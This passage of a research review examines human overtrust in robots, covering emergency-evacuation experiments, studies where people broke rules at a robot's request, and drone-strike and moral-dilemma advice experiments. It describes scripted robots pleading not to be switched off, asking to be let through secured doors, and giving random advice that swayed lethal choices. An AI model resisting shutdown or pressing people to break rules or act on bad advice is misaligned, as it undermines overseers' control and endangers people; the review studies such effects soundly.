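Fewer people followed the robot in virtual reality than in the mock fire, perhaps because the virtual robot was leading them towards a threat they could see or hear, while the robot in Georgia was leading them away from smoke. The use of virtual reality is a less likely explanation, because *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* found that people chose exits in much the same way in matched real and virtual buildings. The dark-room follow-up also supports the first explanation, since fewer people followed the robot there once its directions looked bad. People seem to weigh what they can see against what the robot tells them, and many give the robot too much weight.

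### When the robot says to stay

A robot can also endanger people by keeping them where they are. UC Merced's *How I AI*, a profile of Holbrook's laboratory, mentions an experiment in which over half the participants delayed evacuating because a robot told them to stay.

The profile gives no sample size or comparison group and doesn't specify whether this was part of the December experiment. The missing comparison group is a serious gap because people often fail to leave when an alarm sounds, even without a robot. If four in ten would have lingered anyway, a robot that raised the figure to just over half had a modest influence, but if nobody would have lingered, its influence was huge. The result for the switched-off robot suggests that few people linger in these simulations, but "sought safety" there included hiding, so it doesn't show how many left the building promptly.

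Staying can also be the right decision. In the shooting protocol, hiding behind the whiteboard is safer than entering a hallway where someone is shooting. The robot's advice to hide is bad only because usable exits are nearby, and a participant has to notice them to know the advice is wrong.

Still, people may obey an instruction to stay more readily than an instruction to walk into a fire. Staying requires them to do nothing, and the danger grows gradually, so there is no single moment when the robot is clearly wrong. Similarly, when the robot in Georgia pointed to the dark room, two volunteers didn't follow its directions but waited beside it instead of leaving. Holbrook says in the profile that his team is trying to understand when people stop feeling personally responsible because the robot is "in charge". Someone who feels that way might well wait for the next instruction.

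### Why did they follow?

People may have followed the robot because they overestimated it, which is the researchers' main interpretation. People may also have made a reasonable guess, gone along with what the experimenters seemed to want, or been too stressed to look around. The two main experiments differ in how well they rule out these other explanations.

| Possible reason | 2016 mock fire | 2026 virtual emergency |
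|---|---|---|
| People would have gone that way without a robot | Cannot exclude | Excludes |
| The robot probably knew a safe route | Cannot exclude | Makes unlikely |
| The experimenters seemed to want people to follow | Cannot exclude | Cannot exclude, except as the reason for the gap between the two robots |
| Stress narrowed people's attention | Cannot exclude | Excludes only the idea that stress alone hid the exits |

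#### A reasonable guess

A volunteer in the mock fire was in an unfamiliar building with a machine labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", which somebody had evidently built and put there for this purpose. Robinette warned in Computerworld that people seem to take a robot's stated abilities at face value. But people treat fire wardens the same way, and they are usually right to do so.

The guess might still be reasonable after the robot's earlier mistakes. Suppose a volunteer initially thought there was an 80% chance that the robot knew a safe way out, and lowered this to 60% after watching it go into the wrong room. If they thought the smoky hallway had only a 50% chance of being safe, they should follow the robot in either case, so their loss of confidence wouldn't change their behaviour. An experiment that records only which way people went cannot detect that loss, so the volunteers in Georgia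 may have been paying close attention to the robot's record.

The guess is much harder to defend in the virtual emergency. The robot had already got lost in the building it was offering to lead people out of. It led them towards flames or gunfire, and in the 2023 version of the shooting, participants could see other people escaping through exits close by. The robot might have known something they didn't, such as the position of a second gunman, but nothing in the scenario suggested it. A reasonable guess should also depend on how capable the robot seemed, but people's ratings of its intelligence were not associated with whether they followed it.

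#### Going along with the experimenters

Georgia Tech researchers asked volunteers to follow the robot before the mock fire began and never withdrew the request, so some may have thought it still applied when the alarm went off. According to The Christian Science Monitor, the researchers considered this possibility, and also that participants may have been acting out of politeness or may have known they weren't in real danger. The experiment could not distinguish these explanations from trust in the robot.

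The researchers in Merced took more care. Their participants explored freely at the start, so they probably didn't think the software required them to stay with the robot. But they could know they were allowed to leave without thinking the experimenters wanted them to. The robot is also effectively a member of the research team. It explains the task in the real laboratory, teaches participants to walk in the virtual one, tells them which button to press for the elevator and leads the tours. By the time the shooting starts, participants have been following its instructions for quite a while, and those instructions have always matched what the experimenters wanted.

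The group with the switched-off robot doesn't settle this, because those participants had no request to go along with. They fled to safety, which shows that they understood the scenario and were willing to act it out. A person can act out escaping when alone, or following a guide when there is one, without being frightened in either case.

The difference between the robots is better evidence that people weren't only trying to please the experimenters. The same experimenters used both robots, so that motive alone should have led people to follow both equally often. The extra 20 percentage points for the human-like robot must have another cause, unless it seemed more like an official representative. Deference to the experimenters could still account for much of the 49% who followed the other robot.

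#### Narrowed attention

According to 홍's summary, the researchers in Merced suggest that extreme stress narrows what people see and consider, and strengthens their urge to rely on others. This urge is usually helpful, but it becomes dangerous if people regard a fallible machine as a well-meaning companion. Georgia Tech's idea that its robot had become an authority figure is similar, because GTRI's release links it to time pressure.

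Stress by itself didn't prevent people from finding safety, since everyone in the group whose robot was switched off found it under the same smoke, heat and screams. An explanation based on stress would therefore have to be that stress fixes people's attention on the robot, so that they miss exits they would otherwise have seen. This may be true, but neither experiment tested it, because neither included a calm version in which the same robot gave the same bad directions. The eye-tracking and pupil measurements in the protocol by Holbrook and colleagues could help test it.

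Some evidence suggests that a robot doesn't automatically get people's attention in an emergency. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) notes that in earlier simulations people often followed the crowd despite the robot's suggestions. Those simulations were probably less frightening, so they don't refute the explanation, but they suggest that people in an emergency look for someone to follow and that a robot is only one of the options.

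#### Overestimating the robot

Most people in the virtual emergency showed overtrust, but the term explains their behaviour only if it means they held a mistaken belief. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may underestimate either the harm that could come from following the robot or the chance that its recommendation is wrong. Alan Wagner, who worked on the mock fire and later collaborated with the Merced team, favours an explanation of the second kind. He says in GTRI's release that people seem to think robots "know more about the world than they really do".

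The finding about liking does not fit well with this explanation. If people had followed because they overestimated the robot's knowledge, those who thought it more intelligent should have been the most likely to follow, and apparently they weren't. A rating of general intelligence is a crude measure, since someone might think a robot unintelligent but still assume it has the floor plan. Even so, the evidence from Merced suggests that many people followed the robot without first considering whether it knew the way, much as they would follow a friend who confidently sets off in the wrong direction.

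## Do people break a stated rule when a robot asks them to?

Many people break a stated rule when a robot asks them to, although the share depends heavily on the rule and the request. When a robot in one laboratory asked participants not to switch it off, a third left it on, even though the experimenter had told them to switch it off. At the locked doors of two student dormitories, 19% of people who were alone let in a plain robot, and 76% let in one carrying cookies. Hardly anyone in these experiments had to hurry, so the figures mostly reflect what people do when they have time to think.

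People who follow a robot past an exit sign are ignoring a safety rule of sorts, but they may believe the robot knows a better way out. That explanation is less convincing when an experimenter has just told someone what to do and a robot asks for the opposite, because the person already knows what the rule requires and the robot usually offers no new facts about it.

### When the rule is unclear

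In *The Effect of Interdependence and Co-presence on Compliance with a Rule-breaking Robot*, Geitung (2025) studied this conflict in a virtual-reality warehouse at Utrecht University. Participants sorted boxes by colour, following the experiment's rules. At certain points, a box of ambiguous colour appeared, and a virtual robot asked the participant to do something that broke the rules.

Geitung tested whether people comply more readily with a robot they work closely with. In the collaboration version, participants depended on the robot to bring them the boxes. In the coexistence version, the robot did an unrelated job nearby. Compliance rates and hesitation times did not differ significantly between the two versions. Hesitation is worth measuring because a person who does what the robot asks after a long pause has probably noticed the conflict, whereas someone who does it at once may not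 have.

Participants' accounts suggested that the logic of the task mattered more to them than their working relationship with the robot. This is plausible because some boxes were ambiguous. If the rules send blue boxes to one shelf and green boxes to another, for example, it is unclear where a turquoise box belongs. A robot that suggests a shelf may seem to be solving a problem, even if the rules forbid its solution. Geitung lists ambiguous instructions among the experiment's weaknesses. Participants who followed the robot when they weren't sure what the rules required may not have thought they were breaking any.

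Two other weaknesses could have hidden a real effect. The task was short, so participants had little time to start treating the robot as a colleague. Compliance may also have been too high in both versions to leave much room for a difference. Geitung recommends using longer tasks and more emotionally charged situations, and asking participants how much they felt they depended on the robot. Asking them seems the most useful, because otherwise nobody can tell whether fetching boxes made people feel dependent.

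### When the instruction is clear

Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, also varied the working relationship, but they gave participants an instruction that was hard to misread. The 106 student participants had to switch off a Nao, a small humanoid robot, at the end of a task. As they were about to, it said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark." The experimenter was secretly controlling it from behind a partition in the same room.

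The task was a game about crossing a board of 21 tiles. Some participants supervised the robot, allowing or forbidding each of its moves. Others played as its equals, and each player allowed or forbade the other's moves. In a third group, participants described a route to the robot, and neither depended on the other. The share who didn't switch the robot off was 29% among the supervisors, 34% among the equals and 36% in the third group. These differences weren't statistically significant, but with only 33 to 38 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points.

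The relationship did seem to affect how quickly people decided. Supervisors were faster to refuse the robot and slower to give in. Őrsi and colleagues think people who had been in charge of the robot were the least willing to accept that it could control them. The researchers timed the decisions by hand with a phone, but the average decision took 19.6 seconds, so small timing errors probably didn't matter much.

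The overall figure of 33% represents the 35 people who paused to tell the experimenter that they didn't want to follow the instruction or didn't know what to do. They all switched the robot off after the experimenter assured them that doing so was safe and wouldn't harm it.

The earlier experiment that Őrsi and colleagues built on included a group in which the robot stayed silent, which theirs did not. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, had 85 people plan a week's activities and play a question-and-answer game with a Nao robot. A voice over the loudspeakers then told them they could switch it off if they liked. When the robot said nothing, 1 of 42 people left it on. When it begged them not to switch it off and said it was scared, 13 of 43 (30%) left it on.

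Horstmann and colleagues gave participants a choice, so leaving the robot on didn't break a rule. Participants disagreed about whether the announcement was a request or a free choice, but it was weaker than an instruction. The 30% in this experiment isn't directly comparable with the 33% in the later one, because Horstmann and colleagues counted only people who never tried to switch the robot off, while the later figure also includes people who only asked for help. The similar percentages therefore don't show that the instruction made no difference. Measuring its effect would require testing both versions in the same laboratory and counting compliance in the same way.

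#### Why people hesitated

In Horstmann and colleagues' experiment, some of the people who left the robot on said they felt sorry for it or didn't want to act against its will. Others were curious about what it would do next or worried about doing something wrong, and some pointed out that they had a choice. The researchers draw on media equation theory, which holds that people apply social rules to machines that behave a little like people. The theory fits the pity well, but a person can be curious about a robot or afraid of breaking it without treating it as a social being.

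People who switched off the robot took 10 seconds on average when it objected, compared with 4.7 seconds when it stayed silent. Among those who heard an objection, people took longest (14.4 seconds) if the robot had been businesslike until then, perhaps because its sudden show of fear seemed out of character. They took only 6.2 seconds if it had been chatty and made jokes. The robot's earlier friendliness had no significant effect on whether people left it on.

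Őrsi and colleagues looked for feelings and attitudes that predicted whether people switched the robot off. In their final statistical model, people who reported more tension over the robot's plea were more likely to leave it on, and so were people who had felt less comfortable with the robot. People with more negative attitudes to robots in general were more likely to switch it off.

The evidence for these findings is limited. The model accounted for only about 10% of the variation in what people did, and the researchers arrived at it after a larger model failed to predict the decision. When they compared the two groups' negative attitudes directly, they found no significant difference.

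The link with tension is also partly circular. After deciding, participants rated their tension by responding to statements that they had been very unsure about switching the robot off and had struggled to choose between the robot and the experimenter. Őrsi and colleagues counted people who told the experimenter they didn't know what to do as not switching the robot off, and those people would naturally agree with both statements.

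### When breaking the rule could harm someone

Leaving a robot on harms nobody, and people can switch it off a minute later. They might be less willing to comply when a request could cause harm. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015), a home companion robot made unusual requests. These included throwing away private letters and pouring orange juice into a flower pot, according to *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017). Such requests conflict with ordinary respect for other people's belongings, though not necessarily with a stated rule.

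Compliance depended less on whether the robot had made mistakes than on what it asked participants to do. They were less willing to do things they couldn't undo, such as pouring orange juice into the soil, than things they could, such as throwing a letter in the bin. It is reassuring that people considered the consequences, but it also means that high compliance with harmless requests is a poor guide to what people would do if a robot asked for something dangerous.

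Booth and colleagues tested whether people would break a security rule for a robot at two Harvard dormitories that only people with an access card could enter. Signs at the secure doors discouraged piggybacking (letting an unauthorised person follow you in), and students had received an email less than a week earlier about thieves who did this. A wheeled robot with a hidden operator waited by the door and asked passers-by to let it in.

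The 108 participants didn't know they were in an experiment until the researchers approached them afterwards, so they couldn't have been trying to please the experimenters. But Booth and colleagues couldn't control who arrived alone and who arrived with friends.

Three of the 16 people who were alone let the plain robot in, compared with 10 of the 14 groups. Booth and colleagues suggest that the presence of other people may have been reassuring, and that some group members may have suppressed their doubts. One person in a group asked the robot whether it had an access card. The robot repeated its request without answering, and the group let it in.

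To test whether the rule deterred people, the researchers also had the robot ask to be let out, which posed less of a security risk. Of the 10 people approached alone, four (40%) helped it, compared with 19% of individuals asked to let it in. Booth and colleagues conclude that individuals were as likely to let the robot in as out, because the difference wasn't statistically significant. The sample is too small to support that conclusion, and the rule may well have deterred some people.

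#### A robot with a reason

The robot was much more successful when it carried a box of cookies with the logo of an invented delivery company and added, "I am making a delivery." This persuaded 16 of 21 people who were alone and eight of 10 groups. Many people who met the plain robot said they couldn't tell what it was for. Nobody who met the delivery robot gave that as a reason for their decision, and almost all of them thought it was delivering cookies.

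The robot's obvious purpose probably made it look legitimate, but the experiment can't show whether giving a reason would have been enough on its own, because the explanation came with a logo and a box of cookies. The Nao's plea also combined a request with an expression of fear. None of these experiments compared the same request with and without a reason, so the effect of giving a reason is unknown.

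#### Letting in a possible bomb

People mentioned that the robot might be a bomb in 15 of the 72 encounters at the dormitories, and they helped it in 13 of those 15. Booth and colleagues treat every successful entry as overtrust, which they define as a belief that the robot won't deceive anyone or put them at risk. But a person who suspects that a robot is a bomb doesn't believe this, so it would be more accurate to say that these people complied without trusting the robot. They may have felt that refusing would be rude or, as the researchers suggest, assumed that somebody else would deal with the danger.

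People who didn't mention a bomb helped the robot in 51% of encounters. The difference falls just short of statistical significance, and the interview questions may have exaggerated it. Booth and colleagues report asking people who helped the robot what concerns they'd had, but asking people who refused why they refused. Someone who refused because they were in a hurry or found the robot strange would have had less reason to mention a bomb.

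### How many people would break the rule anyway?

People also break rules without a robot's encouragement, especially when following the rule is inconvenient. Chang, Luebbers and colleagues studied a case in which a machine applied a rule that people were tempted to break, in *Human Non-Compliance with Robot Spatial Ownership Communicated via Augmented Reality*. The 20 participants collected toy blocks from bins in a mock warehouse while a drone flew around on a simulated inventory task.

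The participants wore headsets that showed a coloured grid on the real floor. Blue squares were for the person, red ones were for the drone and yellow ones were unassigned. Participants had written instructions to walk only on blue. They could select a bin to request access, and a blue path to it would appear.

Partway through, once a participant had reached a certain bin, the researchers turned most of the floor red and removed the path back for 60 seconds. Participants didn't know how long they would have to wait. Five of the 20 walked back across the forbidden squares. Three of them were in a version where the person and the drone took turns on the floor, and two were in a version where they shared it.

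Some participants thought the system had a fault, and one explained that "it seemed like there was a glitch so I broke the rule". Another crossed the red squares because "I can see that it's safe". Others looked for a solution within the system. Eleven people selected the "Home" sign, and seven considered asking for another bin, hoping to get a new path. Four trusted that a path would eventually appear.

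Chang and colleagues regard the rule-breaking as a sign of overtrust. All 20 participants said they had felt safe near the drone, although nobody had told them how reliable it was. Some apparently broke the rule because they were confident they knew what the drone would do. But people who walked across a red floor also followed their own judgement over the system's guidance. They may have trusted the drone too much and the coloured floor too little, which a single measure of trust in "the system" would not show.

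A quarter of the 20 participants broke the rule without a robot asking them to, but with so few people the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to nearly half. Horstmann and colleagues included a similar baseline for the switch-off request, a robot that stayed silent. The Utrecht warehouse study had no such baseline because the robot made its request in both versions.

The dormitory experiment has no baseline for how many people would have let in a human stranger. Booth and colleagues cite a report on American airports in which undercover agents followed employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. That was in 1999, when airport security was less strict, but it suggests that people can be very lax about such rules without a robot involved.

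### Does it matter who made the rule?

A large online experiment from Bonn casts some doubt on the idea that people side with a human rule over a robot's request because a machine has no right to tell anyone what to do. The experiment had no robot and no emergency, and participants only read that an AI had chosen a rule.

Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, showed 977 Americans a screen with 20 coins, each worth 10 cents. One coin disappeared every second until the participant pressed a stop button, and the participant kept the rest. The rule was to wait until a minus sign changed to a plus sign, which took 12 seconds, so following it cost at least $1.20 of a possible $2. There was no penalty for breaking the rule, and doing so harmed nobody.

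Of the participants who read that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, 64.3% kept it, compared with 63.9% of those who read that it came from another American user of the website where the researchers had recruited them. With nearly 490 people in each group, a true difference of more than about six percentage points is unlikely. The researchers had predicted that more people would keep the human's rule.

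The result is surprising partly because participants felt less close to ChatGPT (an average of 3.9 on an 11-point scale) than to a fellow user (5.7). Within each group, people who felt closer to whoever had set the rule expected more support for it and were more willing to follow it, in line with what others did or approved of.

More than a third of participants broke the rule, whether the AI or the human had set it. The human was an anonymous stranger, not a manager or a fire warden, so the experiment doesn't show that AI has as much authority as people in general. The researchers also presented the rule themselves in both cases, so participants may have been deferring to them.

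Participants also never had to choose between conflicting requests from a human and an AI. The experiment shows that many people will follow a pointless and costly rule from an AI when nobody contradicts it, but it didn't test whether they would break a human's rule because an AI asked them to.

The robots also differed in how much authority they seemed to have to waive a rule. In the switch-off experiment with a clear instruction, the experimenter had supplied the robot, so a participant could reasonably wonder whether the instruction still applied. At Harvard, passers-by had no particular reason to think the robot had the university's permission to enter. This might explain why so few people who were alone let the plain robot in, although it doesn't explain why most groups did.

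### Comparing the experiments

Ranking these experiments by compliance rate would be misleading because they differ in so many ways. A low rate might be due to a clear rule, a possible harm or a robot with no obvious purpose.

| Experiment | Rule and who set it | Who could suffer if people broke it | Could people undo it? | Time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utrecht virtual warehouse | The experiment's sorting rules, unclear for some boxes | Nobody | Only virtual boxes were at stake | None described |
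| Switch-off with an instruction | The experimenter's clear instruction | Nobody | Yes | None |
| Switch-off with a choice | No rule, only an offer | Nobody | Yes | None |
| Home robot's odd requests | Ordinary respect for belongings | The owner of the letters or plant | Depends on the request | None described |
| Harvard dormitories | The university's clear rule, with signs at the doors | Residents | Difficult once the robot is inside | None |
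| Augmented-reality warehouse | The experimenters' clear rule, which the display applied | The participant | Not after a collision | No deadline, but an unexplained wait |
| Bonn coins task | A clear but arbitrary rule from ChatGPT or a stranger | Nobody | No, people had one attempt | A coin disappeared every second |

Only the coins task had a visible countdown, which made it expensive to obey but didn't force anyone to think quickly. Participants read the rule and answered questions about the payments before the coins began to disappear, so they could decide what to do without hurrying. In the augmented-reality warehouse, participants couldn't see the 60-second timer, and the wait probably made them impatient rather than rushed.

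None of the experiments tested whether a deadline makes people more likely to break a rule at a robot's request. Some participants had plenty of time to consult a person instead of choosing between the rule and the robot. In the experiment by Őrsi and colleagues, participants could tell the experimenter they were unsure. One student at Harvard ran to fetch a security guard, who knew about the experiment and let the student and the robot in. People in a real emergency may not be able to find anyone to ask.

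Without that help, people in a hurry might do what the robot says because arguing with it takes time, or they might stick to the rule because they already know it. In the switch-off experiment with a clear instruction, people who obeyed the experimenter generally decided faster than those who gave in to the robot, which weakly suggests that people in a hurry would follow the rule. But these people chose how long to take, and someone who needs 20 seconds to decide may not make the same choice in five.

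## Do people reverse their own life-and-death judgements when a robot disagrees?

In simulations, people often reverse their life-and-death judgements when a robot disagrees, at least when they are unsure and cannot check. In two experiments about drone strikes, people changed their initial identification of a target in 58% and 67% of the cases where the robot disagreed, although it agreed or disagreed at random. About half of a group of US military cadets changed their answer to a moral dilemma after a robot advised them, but a human adviser had much the same effect. West Point cadets were harder to sway in a timed task with text-only advice, which is one reason to doubt that trained operators would behave like the people in the drone experiments.

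### The drone task

Participants in experiments by Holbrook and colleagues had to decide whether a drone should fire a missile at a building. They saw eight grey aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each. Four had a tick for enemies and four had a tilde for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which it had been.

Participants gave an answer and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The robot then agreed or disagreed, and they answered and rated their confidence again. After another comment from the robot, they chose whether to fire or withdraw. Each person did this 12 times without learning whether any answer was right. They had very little time to look at the marked photographs, but the unmarked one stayed on the screen for as long as they wanted, so they had no deadline for deciding.

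The robot told participants that it could process images of this kind, that it could be wrong and that the final decision was theirs. It actually couldn't process the images. It agreed with half of each person's first answers and disagreed with the other half, regardless of whether they were correct. It also agreed with everyone in the practice round, which may have made a good first impression.

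Participants saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. The researchers told them that sparing enemies would also lead to civilian deaths, so they couldn't avoid harm by always refusing to fire. One experiment took place in a laboratory with 135 undergraduates, and the other online with 423 American adults. The online sample left out anyone who didn't report taking the task seriously.

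### What the random advice did to accuracy

When a robot disagrees at random with someone who is usually right, the robot is usually wrong. Suppose a person makes 180 decisions and initially gets 70% right. The robot disagrees with 90 of them, of which 63 were right and 27 were wrong. If the person switches in two thirds of these cases regardless of who is right, they give up 42 right answers and correct 18 wrong ones, leaving 39 of the 90 right, or 43%. They keep their answers in the 90 cases where the robot agreed, and 70% of those are right. Their overall accuracy therefore falls from 70% to 57%.

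The same calculation with each experiment's own figures doesn't quite match what Holbrook and colleagues report.

| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Switch rate (identifications) | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Disagreements that ended in a firing decision contrary to the first identification | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Expected accuracy in disagreements if people switched regardless of who was right | 46% | 45% |
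| Reported accuracy in disagreements | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Approximate final accuracy over all decisions, from the reported figures | 63% | 53% |

In the laboratory, people did better than the simple calculation predicts because they were more likely to switch when their first answer was wrong. The reported figures imply that they gave up about 72% of their wrong answers, but also about 53% of their right ones. This fits the researchers' statistical model, in which the odds of switching were about 2.3 times higher after a wrong answer. In Schemmer and colleagues' terms, relative AI reliance (the share of wrong answers people gave up) was about 0.72, and relative self-reliance (the share of right answers they kept) was about 0.47.

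The online result is harder to explain. Accuracy of 41.3% is lower than indiscriminate switching would produce. To reach it, people would have had to give up about 70% of their right answers but only 62% of their wrong ones. Yet Holbrook and colleagues report that people online were also less likely to switch when they had been right. If that tendency was as strong as their model indicates, accuracy in disagreements should have been roughly 52%. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, given about 2,500 disagreements. One of the figures may be wrong, or the researchers may have calculated accuracy from a different set of answers. This problem affects the reported 24-point fall in accuracy but not the switch rate.

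People's accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points when the robot disagreed with them. Over all 12 rounds, it fell by about nine points in the laboratory and 12 points online, because people almost never changed an answer that the robot had endorsed. UC Merced's *Study* (2024), a news release about the experiments, reports that about 70% of first choices and about 50% of final choices were right. Readers could easily mistake that difference for the drop over the whole task.

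The robot also had more success talking people out of firing than into it. In both experiments, people who had first seen an enemy were more likely to change their identification and their decision about firing than people who had first seen civilians. Holbrook and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that participants were reluctant to kill, even in a simulation. An average switch rate therefore overstates how easily a robot could persuade someone to attack a target they believed to be civilian.

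### Was it unreasonable to switch?

Participants' mean confidence in their first answers was about 55 out of 100 in the laboratory and 56 online. The scale ran from "not at all" to "extremely" confident, so these aren't probabilities, but participants don't seem to have realised how well they were doing. In the online experiment, they rated their own ability at the task at 2.85 out of 5 and the robot's at 3.78. Someone who believes the robot is better has a good reason to defer to it.

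Participants got no feedback, so they had very little evidence that the robot was useless. Holbrook and colleagues argue that people might have noticed something was wrong with a robot that disagreed half the time. But a person who thinks they are guessing should expect even a perfect robot to disagree that often. A person who knew they were right 72% of the time would expect a perfect robot to disagree in three or four of the 12 rounds, and would still see six or more disagreements about 9% of the time by chance.

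This doesn't justify how often people switched, because the robot had told them it was fallible and they had been shown no evidence that it was good at the task. The switching was overtrust, but it is weaker evidence that people reasoned badly from what they knew.

People tended to give way when they were already less sure. In the laboratory, those who kept their answer after a disagreement had started with a confidence of 66, compared with 49 for those who switched. The online figures were almost the same (67 and 50). Switching did little to raise confidence, which stayed at about 48 in the laboratory and rose by four points online. Many people therefore made their decision about the missile while roughly as unsure as before.

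The robot's agreement may be just as worrying as its disagreement. When it agreed, people kept their answer and became 16 points more confident in both experiments, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right. Counting only reversals would not reveal this effect. If a robot agreed with a real operator who had wrongly identified a target, the operator might feel sure enough to stop looking for more evidence.

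#### Did people switch because they thought the robot was competent?

People who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to switch. Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people switched at least partly because they trusted its competence, not just out of deference or a wish to conform. In the virtual fire and shooting described earlier, however, ratings of the robot's intelligence mattered less than whether people liked it. A possible reason is that remembering a symbol seems like something an intelligent machine would be good at, whereas people in a fire may follow whoever sets off first.

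However, participants in the drone experiments rated the robot after the last round. Someone who had just given way to it several times might call it intelligent to make sense of what they had done. The experiments would be more convincing if participants had rated the robot before it first disagreed. The robot also put some social pressure on people, with remarks such as "Thank you for changing your mind".

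The experiments also did not include a human adviser who disagreed at random, or a group that answered twice without advice. A hesitant student might change their answer just as often if another student disagreed.

### A physical robot, a projected one and a talking box

In the laboratory, 66 people worked with RoboThespian, a life-sized humanoid robot that stood two metres away, turned towards the images and gestured. The other 69 saw an animated version projected on a screen at the same height. Holbrook and colleagues expected the physical robot to have more influence, but they found no significant difference in switching, firing or confidence. People rated the physical robot slightly more intelligent (4.09 out of 5, against 3.86).

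The experiment was too small to rule out that the robot's physical presence had a sizable effect in either direction. Both versions also had an expressive face and a conversational manner, which may have mattered more than being in the room.

The online experiment therefore compared three virtual robots. The first was the same animated humanoid, and the second was a motionless machine with cameras that spoke the same lines. The third looked like the second and explained the task aloud, but gave its verdicts only in a text box. People switched in 67.9% of disagreements with the humanoid, 68.9% with the talking machine and 65.1% with the machine that gave its verdicts in text. The researchers report that the two robots that spoke their verdicts influenced identifications significantly more than the third, but the gap was only three or four percentage points.

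The humanoid appearance seems to have added nothing, since the talking machine did just as well. People also rated the quiet machine nearly as intelligent as the humanoid (3.97 and 4.00). Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may judge whether a robot suits the task, and that classifying images doesn't require a face. A human-like robot might have a bigger advantage if the task were to judge someone's intentions.

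### Moral advice after months of working together

The drone task has a right answer, so people who defer to the robot do so on a question of fact. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied disagreements about whose lives to save. They also addressed another weakness of most experiments, which is that participants have only just met the robot.

The 62 US military cadets had worked with an adviser for three months in a military strategy course. For 41 of them, the adviser was a Furhat robot, a human-like head with a projected face on a fixed base. The other 21 had a human adviser who gave the same kind of help, such as gathering intelligence and validating targets, in command-and-control exercises.

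After a final simulation, the cadets faced a dilemma in which they had to choose among five outcomes of a war. At one extreme, all the soldiers died and all the civilians lived, with about 6 million deaths. At the other, all the civilians died and all the soldiers lived, with about 4 million deaths. The other three were compromises. The cadets first chose without advice. The adviser then recommended minimizing total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, and the cadets chose again. Finally, the same adviser recommended minimizing civilian deaths, and the cadets chose a third time.

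After the first recommendation, 20 of the 41 cadets advised by a robot changed their answer (49%), as did 10 of the 21 advised by a human (48%). The cadets already knew the death tolls, so the adviser hadn't given them any new facts. After the opposite recommendation, 18 of those 20 cadets with a robot and all 10 with a human changed their answer again.

Tossell and colleagues report that 16 of the 30 ended up back at their first choice, and describe the other 14 as having made a lasting change. That description is a little misleading, because at most one of the 14 kept any of the movement towards the first recommendation. In the whole group, only one cadet finished with less protection for civilians than in their first choice, while 19 finished with more. The rest of the 14 had moved past their starting point in the direction of the advice they had just heard.

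This could mean that moral advice has strong but brief effects. It could also mean that the cadets more readily accepted advice close to what they already believed, since the typical first choice favoured civilians. Every cadet heard the recommendations in the same order, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. It also had no group that answered three times without advice, which would have shown how many people change their minds simply because they are asked again.

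#### Did the robot match the human?

The robot and the human persuaded almost the same share of cadets, but the groups were so small that the true difference could be around 25 percentage points in either direction. The result makes it unlikely that cadets ignore moral advice from robots, but it doesn't show that robots are as persuasive as people.

The comparison is also less embodied than it sounds, because the recommendations arrived as text, which *Robots in the moral loop* lists as a limitation. The cadets knew the robot from months of exercises, but it didn't give them its advice in person. One cadet with a human adviser wrote, "I do not remember who the SIEMA was", using the researchers' name for the adviser, so the relationship may not have been strong in every case.

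The cadets' explanations give some idea of why they changed their judgements. After the first recommendation, about half of those with a robot wrote about reducing the number of deaths, while only eight of the 41 mentioned trusting or relying on it. Some distrusted it outright. One wrote that the robot was a computer program that "does not know moral correctness". Tossell and colleagues infer that cadets weren't obeying blindly, because very few said they were simply following the adviser. This is plausible, but people don't always know why they changed their minds, and an officer in training may not want to admit to following a machine's moral advice.

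The study reports no deadline for any of the three judgements, so its results cover high imagined stakes and a familiar adviser, but not time pressure. They also can't show overtrust, because the dilemma has no agreed right answer. A cadet who changed position twice in a few minutes was easily influenced, but it isn't obvious which of the three answers was wrong.

### West Point cadets and the public

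*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested people under real time limits, but it used text-only advice in an online survey, so its results are useful here only as a comparison. The participants were 236 US Army cadets at West Point and 702 members of the public from nine countries who were no older than 25 and had been to university.

Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, they had either 10 or seven seconds to identify each of 10 aircraft, some with features partly or completely hidden. An AI or a human analyst then usually offered an opinion, and participants could keep or change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained. As in the drone task,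 the advice was correct or incorrect at random.

| Share of answers that people changed after advice | Public | West Point |
|---|---|---|
| All advice | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| From an AI | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| From a human analyst | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Adviser extensively tested and trained | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Adviser still being tested and trained | 11.4% | 4.6% |

The cadets changed their answers about half as often as the public. They were also nearly twice as likely to change them for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still in testing, while this description made almost no difference to the public. Neither group responded significantly differently to AI and human advisers.

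These percentages aren't comparable with the 58% and 67% from the drone experiments, because they include rounds in which the adviser agreed and there was nothing to change. Random advice agrees about half the time, so the rates for disagreements alone would be roughly twice as high. Kahn and colleagues also give overall rates of 23% for the public and 14% for the cadets in their summary statistics, without explaining why these differ from the other percentages. The cadets switched clearly less often than the public in both sets of figures, but how often either group switched is uncertain.

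#### Were the cadets better judges of the advice?

In the easier rounds with AI advice, the public switched to a wrong answer 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%. The difference in how easily they were misled is probably larger, because a person can be misled only if their first answer was right, and the cadets were right more often during practice (77% of the time, against 52% for the public). If accuracy was similar in the timed rounds, wrong advice misled the public in about a third of the cases where it could have, and the cadets in about a tenth.

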